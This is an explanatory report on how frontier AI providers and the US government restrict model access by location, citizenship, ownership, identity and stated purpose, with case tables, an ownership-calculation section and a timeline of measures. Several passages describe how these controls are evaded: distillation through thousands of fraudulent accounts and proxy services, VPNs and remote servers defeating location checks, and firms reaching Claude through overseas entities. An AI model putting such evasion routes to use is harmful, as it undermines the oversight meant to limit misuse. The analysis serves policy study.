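# Restricting access to frontier AI models by nationality, location and identity

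## What an access restriction checks and what it is meant to prevent

An access restriction on a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models at a given time) is a rule about who may use it. The companies that build these models set some of the rules, and governments set others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do not sell to customers in China, and both ask some users for a passport or similar document before letting them use certain features. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In November 2026 the department began to require licences for advanced chips that go into data centres serving Chinese companies remotely.

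Who loses access depends on what the restriction checks. A location rule blocks an American in Shanghai and allows a Chinese student in Boston, while a citizenship rule does the reverse.

### How people reach a model, and who can refuse them

Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer. Most users of Claude or ChatGPT never have the weights. They use a consumer app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. In both cases the developer controls the account and can refuse to open it. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* describes the error message that people in unsupported places see when they try to sign up or create an API key, the credential a program needs to send requests.

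Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, so either the cloud company or Anthropic can refuse a customer. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens some safeguards for security professionals, requires customers who buy through one of these platforms to link their cloud account to Anthropic's portal and apply there. Other firms sell products built on Claude, and such a firm may be the only one that knows who the user is. OpenAI addresses this problem in Daybreak, its programme for security work, by forbidding approved customers to resell their access or share it with outsiders.

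Tools for refusing people on these routes already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed controls on running AI models and found account identification, customer-by-customer licensing and geographic limits in commercial use at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari adds that account identification falls short of the full vetting that regulators require of banks.

That vetting is called know-your-customer, or KYC. The provider verifies who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it wants the service for, before serving it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces the practice to the fight against money laundering and proposes it for the fourth route to a capable model, rented computing. Here a customer rents chips in a data centre and trains or runs a model it chooses. This can happen without an AI developer, so the refusal has to come from the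 data centre's operator or, earlier, from a government that controls the sale of the chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports many US lawmakers' complaint that controls on shipping chips left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips through the cloud. KYC suits this market better than it suits the API because, as Ansari points out, companies that rent computing for training tend to be large, identifiable customers with long jobs, whereas an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many from software.

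The last route is to download the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has no control over who uses it afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests a gated download for fairly strong models below the frontier, in which users register and prove their identity. But this checks only the first recipient, who can copy the file to anyone. Ansari's survey found no control that works adequately against a highly capable state running a model itself. The checks below therefore work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

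### The five checks

Physical location is the simplest thing to check. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API and warns that using it from anywhere else can get an account blocked. The list includes Ghana and Singapore but not China, Hong Kong, Russia or Iran. The provider can see where a connection seems to come from, but it can't tell from that the user's nationality or employer.

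US export law uses the term "foreign person", which does not simply mean a non-citizen. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals from the term. A Chinese citizen on a student visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not. The term also covers organisations. North Dakota State University's staff guide, *What is the definition of a US vs. a foreign person?*, counts a company as a US person if it is incorporated under US law. Everyday language does not always distinguish foreign persons from non-citizens. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the June order as covering "any foreign national", which on its face would include the green card holder.

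Ownership matters because a company can register in one country and be controlled by owners in another. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses, instead checks where a company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered. Neither test applies to private individuals.

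Verified identity means evidence that a person or company is who it claims to be. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number as well (*Identity verification on Claude*). On its own, this only attaches a real name to an account, but other checks depend on the same evidence. Without documents, a provider has only the user's own claim of citizenship. The lack of such evidence became a problem under the June order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic announced that it could not single out foreign persons at short notice, and it switched the two models off for everyone.

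An identity check can also test nationality, depending on which documents it accepts. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* accepts them only from countries on its supported list. The check is only a partial test of nationality because it also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, so a foreigner living in a supported country may have a usable document even if their passport is not accepted.

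Purpose of use is what the customer intends to do with the model. It matters most in trusted access, a tier in which vetted users get capabilities withheld from the general public. Anthropic's cyber programme has one level for defensive work, another for authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, and a third for testing critical systems such as power grids. Nobody can inspect an intention, so applicants mostly provide evidence about their past and present. A testing firm might show a recognised accreditation or a published credit for finding a software flaw, while an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. For the two higher levels, organisations must also attest that they run background checks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders a head start with AI, suggests that developers might go further for higher-risk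 models and allow access only from secured terminals inside controlled facilities.

### Three aims, and where the checks miss

Companies and governments give three main reasons for restricting access, and often give more than one at once.

The oldest worry is that individuals or small groups might use a model to break into computer systems or help make a weapon. OpenAI gave a reason of this type when it began verifying organisations in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes its explanation that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. Identity checks link an account to a name, and purpose checks require the user to describe the work, so both address this worry directly. Location and citizenship checks do little to address it, because a criminal who is a US citizen living in Ohio would pass both.

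When the aim is to deny capability to rival states, the danger no longer depends on the user's character. Anthropic defends its ownership rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. If that is right, the risk would remain even if an engineer at such a company held a genuine passport and described an innocent project truthfully, so of the two checks, only the ownership check addresses it. The November 2026 rule rests on similar reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

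The June order shows how one restriction can mix different aims. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Yet the order applied to foreign persons from every country. Press accounts summarised by Mayer Brown trace it to a warning that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards against misuse. Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else, so to the extent that this was the concern, checking citizenship was a poor way to address it.

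Distillation, the third concern, is training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with those laboratories and lobbies for export controls. It considers unauthorized distillation a security problem because a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and if the copier publishes the weights, no access check will ever apply to the copy.

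Distillation is hard to stop because no single request has to look suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might send. Its figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A reviewer who judged the purpose of each prompt would find nothing to refuse. The location block had already failed because, according to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which pass customers' requests to a model under the services' own accounts. Patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, revealed the campaigns. However, watching for bulk copying will not catch someone who needs one dangerous answer, and a rule barring Chinese-owned companies would not stop a competitor in France from distilling an American model.

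### Five test cases

The table applies each check separately. It uses OpenAI's country list for location, the US "foreign person" definition for citizenship and Anthropic's majority rule for ownership. It assumes that the Boston student is in the United States on a student visa, that the Texas resident still holds a Chinese passport, and that the researcher is a Ghanaian citizen working alone.

| Case | Location | Citizenship | Ownership | Verified identity | Purpose of use |
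|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Shanghai | Stops | Admits | No bearing on a personal account | Admits, on a US passport | Depends on the work |
| Chinese doctoral student in Boston | Admits | Stops | No bearing on a personal account | Anthropic may admit on a passport; OpenAI needs a document from a supported country | Depends on the work |
| US permanent resident in Texas | Admits | Admits | No bearing on a personal account | Admits, on US documents | Depends on the work |
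| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Admits | Stops, as a company not organised under US law | Stops | Admits, on genuine registration papers | Depends on the work |
| Verified security researcher in Ghana | Admits | Stops | No bearing on a personal account | Admits | Can admit for defensive work; offensive tiers take only organisations |

Two of these answers need qualifying. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the June order combined two checks, covering both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. If remote use counts as sending, which lawyers dispute, the American in Shanghai would have needed a licence too. It is also unclear whether the student would pass OpenAI's check. OpenAI's page lists residence permits and work cards as accepted, but it also asks for a document issued by "your country's government".

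Excluding the researcher in Ghana is the hardest to justify. The trusted-access programmes exist to give strong tools to people who find and report software flaws, and both Anthropic and OpenAI accept applications from individuals for defensive work. A citizenship rule aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence would shut out this researcher along with everyone else who is not a US person, with no obvious gain against misuse or distillation. The Texas resident could be planning an attack, and no check on status would stop them.

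### Main measures, January 2021 to November 2026

- **January 2021:** Executive Order 13984 directs the Commerce Department to propose rules making US cloud providers verify their foreign customers.
- **November 2023:** BIS imposes a licence requirement on advanced chips for companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, a date given in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.
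- **January 2024:** Commerce publishes its proposed rule on cloud customers.
- **Summer 2024:** OpenAI blocks access from China, according to Dataconomy.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which includes controls on some model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI introduces ID checks for organisations that use its API.
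- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic extends its regional ban to majority-owned subsidiaries.
- **January 2026:** BIS makes KYC checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip exports to China, in a rule in the Federal Register (2026).
- **April 2026:** Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, a step that Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) looks back on, and starts the ID checks that TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* describes.
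- **12 June 2026:** Commerce issues its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **26 June 2026:** Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction.
- **1 July 2026:** Fable 5 returns worldwide after Commerce withdraws the order, a decision that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports in Lutnick's words.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic divides its cyber programme into three tiers.
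- **19 November 2026:** the BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.

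## Blocking by country and by company ownership

A country block begins with a list of places where a company will serve people. OpenAI treats every place missing from its list as unsupported, so it never has to name a country it refuses. Anthropic and Google also publish lists of supported places. A company then has to work out where each user is from clues such as a request's IP address or the country where a payment card was issued.

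### The three lists

In mid-2026, OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported countries and territories both left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. Anthropic's list is similar. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, names the places missing from the version in force since 12 November 2026, including all of these except Hong Kong. The companies differ on a few other countries. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen but not Venezuela. Google serves Venezuela and Yemen but not Afghanistan or Myanmar. Anthropic serves none of the four. Some gaps may be oversights. For example, Google lists Antarctica and the French Pacific territory of New Caledonia, but not French Polynesia.

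OpenAI's and Google's lists concern where a person is. OpenAI also warns customers against "offering access" to its services in unlisted places, which would cover a firm that builds a product on its API and sells it there. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's policy excludes people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and also companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. On that wording, a programmer in Berlin who works for a Moscow bank may not use Claude, but a Russian there who works for a German firm may. Russian media reported this as a new ban in November 2026, but Meduza found that the May and November lists were identical, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of November's changes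 as clarifications.

Nationality is not one of these tests, but some users suspect that Anthropic applies it. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that in October 2026 people complained online that the company had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which adds that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the cause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes some Chinese passport holders who lost their accounts after a check and others who kept them, which counts against a flat ban on Chinese passports. Anthropic may be treating a passport as one of several clues to location, although a stricter rule enforced inconsistently could produce the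 same pattern.

### Sanctions and company choices

US sanctions explain only part of these lists. Cuba, Iran and North Korea have been under broad US embargoes for decades. OpenAI lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the Russian-occupied regions that the United States also embargoes. Syria is less clear-cut, because the United States ended its main sanctions programme there in 2025 but kept some export controls. The United States sanctions many Russian banks and companies, and some kinds of software service, but does not embargo the whole country.

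The three companies' lists differ, even though all three are American and subject to the same sanctions law. Since Google can serve Venezuela, and OpenAI can serve Afghanistan and Myanmar, a blanket US ban can't be the reason their competitors don't. A company might still worry about accidentally dealing with a sanctioned official in one of these countries, or consider the market too small to justify the trouble.

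The exclusion of China also seems to be largely a choice. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company publishes before selling shares to the public. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing warns investors that future laws or orders could restrict Anthropic from serving customers linked to China. The warning would make little sense if existing law already restricted service to all such customers.

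A cloud platform may also sell access to a model on different terms. On its page, Google tells developers in unlisted countries to try the Gemini API in Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in a later copy of the page (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). Anthropic allows no such alternative, since its exclusions cover cloud platforms and resellers as well as its own app and API, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026).

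### Locating a user

A provider can look up a request's network address in a database that assigns addresses to countries. The result shows where the last machine to handle the request appears to be. That country is usually right when someone's phone connects directly, but if a server makes the request on a person's behalf, the person could be anywhere. According to Google's *Available regions*, the location check for Colab, a Google service that runs users' code on remote machines, applies to the machine's region and not the user's. In principle, a student in Minsk could pass because the machine was in Iowa. People can also exploit this weakness deliberately with a VPN, which relays their traffic through another country.

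The check can also refuse people in supported countries. In *Cannot access Google's Gemini API from a Cloudflare Worker*, a post on a Google forum, a developer in Melbourne describes being told that their location was unsupported. Their program ran on Cloudflare, which runs customers' code in data centres around the world. Another developer, in *Gemini API Access Issue*, got the same error from a server that several lookup tools placed in San Jose, California. Google's database may have placed the address somewhere else. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the check fails.

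A phone number is a second clue to a user's location. Anthropic requires users of the Claude app both to be in a supported place and to have a phone number from one (*I don't have a phone number from a supported location*). The number shows that the user can receive messages on a line issued there, but people often keep their numbers when they move. A Russian who has just settled in Berlin and still has a Moscow number would fail the phone check. Someone who went back to Moscow with a German SIM card would pass it, but would fail an accurate check of their network address.

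Payment details are harder to invent because a bank has normally verified its customer before issuing a card. On its support pages, Anthropic tells customers whose cards fail to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported billing location. The card identifies the issuing bank's country, but the customer types in the billing address, and the bank may not compare it with its own records. Neither establishes where the customer is today. A company card does not identify the employee using the service, and someone on a free plan may never enter a card.

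Requiring all these clues to agree makes the block harder to get past, but it also turns away more legitimate users. If three independent checks each wrongly rejected 2% of legitimate users, requiring all three would reject 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. In practice, the errors would repeatedly affect the same people, mainly recent migrants and frequent travellers.

### OpenAI's cut-off of July 2024

In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China that it would enforce its existing country restrictions more strictly by blocking them. China was already missing from its list of supported countries. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives 9 July as the starting date. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quotes an OpenAI spokeswoman on "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions.

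Developers who wanted to comply sometimes could not tell what to fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one who had several API keys and did not know which one the offending traffic was using. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support staff said the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. This traffic made up about 5% of the total, and a program running on Cloudflare had apparently triggered the warning.

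OpenAI's Chinese competitors Alibaba and the Tencent-backed start-up Zhipu AI posted notices inviting developers who used OpenAI to switch to their products, BNN Bloomberg reported.

Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, did not impose the same block. OODA Loop reports a Microsoft statement that nothing had changed and that eligible customers in China could still use models hosted outside the country. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* describes a narrower arrangement, in which Hong Kong customers could use OpenAI's models through Azure but Microsoft directed mainland users to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet. On either account, some customers in Chinese territory could still use OpenAI's models.

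### Anthropic's ownership rule

Even a perfect country block would not stop a Chinese company from opening an account through its Singapore office. In September 2025 Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions were doing this, and it extended its ban to organisations they control. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the state, that the companies might distil its models, and that they might use Claude to compete with American and allied technology firms. The last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those firms.

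Anthropic bars organisations whose ownership structure subjects them to control from an unsupported region. This "includes" majority-owned organisations, so a company below the 50% threshold may still be barred if it is subject to such control.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* puts the cost of the ban in the low hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue and reports that an Anthropic executive admitted some business would go to competitors. It also calls the rule the first of its kind from a major US AI company. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already publicly called for technological sanctions on China.

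Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the S-1 figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper's calculation that this share equals $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. These figures cover violations of any rule, so the part due to regional restrictions could be much smaller.

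Anthropic's announcement does not say how it will find out who owns a customer, whether customers must declare their owners, how often anyone will check, or what happens when the ownership is unclear. Anthropic asks for a registration number when it verifies an organisation, but the matching entry in a company register may show only the immediate shareholder. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure as one of the routes and adds that Anthropic is expanding its detection systems. If the reports are right, large, well-known companies of the kind the rule targets were still using Claude ten months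 after the announcement.

Critics also doubt that the rule would achieve much even if Anthropic enforced it well. The Decoder argues that Chinese companies have strong models of their own, and that losing Claude will matter only once American developers train on far more computing power than Chinese hardware allows. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argues that the June 2026 order advertises China's open models to the rest of the world by cutting off non-Americans. This applies less well to the ownership rule, which gives a German company without Chinese shareholders no new reason to worry about losing access. But the notices from Alibaba and Zhipu in 2024 suggest that Chinese developers would quickly offer a replacement to the firms the rule does exclude.

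### Calculating indirect ownership

Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 70% of a Dutch start-up. One way to measure the Chinese company's stake is to multiply the shares along the chain:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

The Chinese company's economic interest in the start-up is 42%, which is below a 50% threshold. This is roughly the share of any dividend that would eventually reach the company. It understates the company's power, because whoever controls the holding company can normally decide how to vote its entire 70% stake in the start-up.

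The US Treasury's 50 percent rule is based on ownership rather than country. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), keeps a list of "blocked persons". Americans must freeze these persons' assets and generally may not do business with them. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), any entity in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, is also blocked, even if it isn't listed.

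Under this method, the Chinese company in the example is the restricted owner. The holding company is restricted because the Chinese company owns at least half of it, and the start-up is restricted because the holding company owns at least half of it. The percentages are not multiplied, so a company at the end of a chain of three 51% stakes would still be restricted, even though the restricted owner's economic interest in it would be only about 13%.

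However, the control method is not always stricter. In the table, the multiplication method uses Anthropic's threshold of more than 50%, and the control method uses the Treasury's threshold of 50% or more.

| What the Chinese company owns | Multiplying the shares | Following control |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of a holding company that owns 70% of the start-up | 42%: escapes | Caught |
| 45% of a holding company that owns 80% of the start-up, plus 20% of the start-up directly | 56%: caught | Escapes, because only the direct 20% counts |
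| Exactly 50% of the start-up | 50%: escapes | Caught |
| 49% of the start-up, with the right to appoint most directors | 49%: escapes | Escapes |

Anthropic's phrase "directly or indirectly" fits both methods, so the wording of the threshold alone does not determine whether the Dutch start-up is excluded. The broader language about control suggests that Anthropic would exclude it, as does the current policy, which, according to Meduza's summary, refers to a controlling stake.

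### Minority stakes and investment funds

The last row of the table shows that the Treasury's rule also has a gap. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a company is not blocked if blocked persons own less than 50% of it, even if they control it by other means. However, OFAC warns Americans to be careful with such companies because it may sanction them later.

If three Chinese companies each own 20% of a start-up, none has a majority, but together they own 60%. OFAC adds together the stakes of all blocked owners. Anthropic's rule may do the same, since it refers to "companies" in the plural, but the wording is not explicit.

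Investment funds are harder to classify because one party supplies most of the money and another makes the decisions. For example, a Cayman Islands fund might own 60% of the Dutch start-up. Chinese companies supplied 45% of the fund's money as passive investors, and a Beijing firm that supplied another 1% manages the fund and votes its shares in the start-up. Chinese companies then own 46% of the fund, so neither method of calculation would block the start-up, although a firm in Beijing controls it. Conversely, if a fund had mostly Chinese money and a manager in Boston, a percentage test would exclude its start-ups even if the Chinese investors had no say in running them.

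The 2025 threshold also counted only companies as owners, so a start-up owned entirely by one person in Shanghai did not meet it. According to Meduza, the current policy counts people too. This closes that gap but requires deciding who is "from" an unsupported region, and whether that includes, for example, a Russian founder who emigrated to Berlin ten years ago.

A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but would also exclude start-ups that only took money from a Chinese venture investor. Anthropic's general wording about control lets the company judge each case separately, but customers can't easily predict the result.

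### The Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, adopted the Treasury's method in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule. The rule mainly concerns the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain goods and technology without a licence. Previously, the restrictions did not cover a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company unless BIS listed it separately, and BIS was concerned that listed companies could simply create new subsidiaries.

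The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed companies together own at least 50%. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%, so C is restricted under the stricter of A's and B's licence requirements. If C owns 50% of Company D, D is restricted too, even though A and B's combined indirect share of it is only 25%.

Unlike Anthropic's rule, the Affiliates Rule depends on which companies are listed, not on where they come from. The Dutch start-up would be restricted only if its Chinese parent, or another owner in the chain, were listed. The Affiliates Rule is also far more explicit about vetting. Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and they can be liable even for violations they did not know about. If an exporter knows that a listed company holds a stake in a customer but cannot determine its size, the exporter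 must resolve the uncertainty, obtain a licence or find an applicable exception before going ahead. A significant minority stake or an overlapping board does not trigger the restriction by itself, but it obliges the exporter to investigate further.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's client note, *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, calls these duties "eye-popping". BIS accepted that checking ownership would take longer than searching a list of names, especially where ownership records are not public, and suggested using commercial screening services. It expected the main Entity List change to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year, so most of the burden would come from checking customers who turn out to be acceptable. BIS also invited comments on whether the 50% threshold was too high.

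The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then the older standard applies, under which the Entity List restrictions don't cover a listed company's legally distinct subsidiary unless BIS has listed it too. The separate headquarters test for advanced chips remains in force.

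## Checking a user's identity before granting access

ID checks give a provider more direct evidence about a customer than network addresses or company registers do. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a vendor called Persona to run these checks.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for "organisations", its term for the accounts that developers, including those working alone, use to reach the API. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), passing the check unlocked advanced models and extra capabilities. One of those models was o3, then among OpenAI's strongest. In *Organization could not be verified*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes trying to use o3 and getting a message to verify first.

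OpenAI's verification requirements now extend beyond its API. The company may require identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes, and it tells customers through a prompt or notice. Advertisers need only business verification.

ax Inc.'s *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a guide by a Japanese software company, follows the identity check from the user's side. The user opens the organisation's settings and starts the verification, which leads to Persona. Anyone working on a computer scans a QR code and continues on a phone, because Persona needs a camera to photograph the user's face.

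OpenAI accepts only an original, physical document that shows the holder's full name, date of birth and portrait. It rejects expired documents, scans, screenshots and digital driving licences. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several can get them blocked.

To verify a business, OpenAI asks for its address and its legal name exactly as it appears in official records. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and for proof that the person submitting the form is authorized to do so. It can check the answers against registration or tax records and run what it calls "compliance or risk screening". It then approves the business, declines it or asks for more information.

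OpenAI still has to receive Persona's result and make its own decision. *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI*, another forum thread, concerns a user whose approval at Persona never registered at OpenAI. Someone replying on behalf of OpenAI's support team offered to verify the ID by hand. OpenAI's rules are now stricter. Staff cannot override a result or give details of the decision, and only some customers get another attempt. A customer who fails keeps the access they already had.

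### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic started checking identity later, in April 2026, and included people who only chat with the model. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the policy covers free accounts and the paid Pro and Max plans. Anthropic may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The integrity-check wording could cover almost any account, so users can't easily predict whether they will have to verify.

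Anthropic is more forgiving than OpenAI when a check fails. It allows several attempts, suggests trying a different document and offers a form for contacting staff. Persona keeps the images, but Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal. An account ban is a separate decision with its own appeal form, although a user who is banned soon after an ID check may not realize this.

Google's location checks for Gemini do not establish who a user is. Anthropic itself vets customers who want to use Claude for security work through Google's cloud.

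### What a successful check establishes

A genuine passport shows its holder's name, date of birth and citizenship. A driving licence shows the name and date of birth but usually not citizenship, because many governments issue licences to foreign residents. OpenAI and Anthropic accept both documents, so neither company can tell from a passed check alone whether a user is American. To apply the US definition of a foreign person, a provider would have to require a document such as a US passport or a green card. Even a passport is not enough to enforce a rule that excludes one nationality, because a person with two citizenships can choose which passport to show.

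The selfie connects the document to the person holding the phone, which makes a stolen licence much less useful. But someone else can still use the account the day after the check. An organisation can also find a willing person to verify on its behalf, as a user points out in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*. That person might be an employee, a paid stand-in or someone who plans to sell the account.

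A match in a business register shows that a company with that name exists, but not that the applicant works there, which is presumably why OpenAI may ask for proof of authority. A match also gives little indication of what the company will do with the model.

Risk screening could catch people whose documents are genuine, but OpenAI does not explain what the screening looks for. Two users in the same forum thread guessed at the answer. One suggested that a pass means the person is not in a sanctioned country and does not match anyone OpenAI has banned. The other replied that there was no evidence Persona checks either of these things.

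Identity checks may hinder distillation more by limiting each person to one account than by revealing the user's name. If that limit had been strictly enforced, distillation on the scale Anthropic reported would have required about 24,000 people with acceptable documents, or a way to forge or buy that many verified accounts. The limit would not stop someone who needs only one account.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

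A request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Developers therefore block a lot of legitimate security work on their general models, and trusted access lifts some of those blocks.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for customers willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it divided access under its Daybreak brand into two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced testing and research.

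OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced requests in a test, such as bypassing a login or combining several software flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue access removed the filters around Sol, but Sol's training still led it to refuse. The results suggest that most of the added danger comes from Red access. Because the test focused on advanced attack techniques, it gives little evidence of how much Blue access helps with ordinary defensive work such as analysing malware.

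OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though it acknowledges that it has made exceptions for a few individuals. It keeps the standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, under Blue and relaxes them only under Red. Access to its strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval on top of Red.

Individuals who want Blue must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device needed to sign in. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over a vetted account, although the owner can still lend the key to someone else.

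Anthropic initially ran two separate schemes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to a group of organisations that secure the most critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program served a wider group but covered only Opus and Sonnet models (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In October 2026 Anthropic made recent Mythos models available in all three tiers of an expanded programme. An independent bug hunter can now apply for a type of model that Anthropic had offered to only a small group of organisations in April. Glasswing members move to the top tier without a new review for the models they already use.

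Anthropic asks applicants for evidence that is hard to fake. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two testers with professional certificates. It also needs a recent client reference, contract or test report, with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and the middle tier within two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed middle-tier decisions. The top tier has no target time, partly because Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

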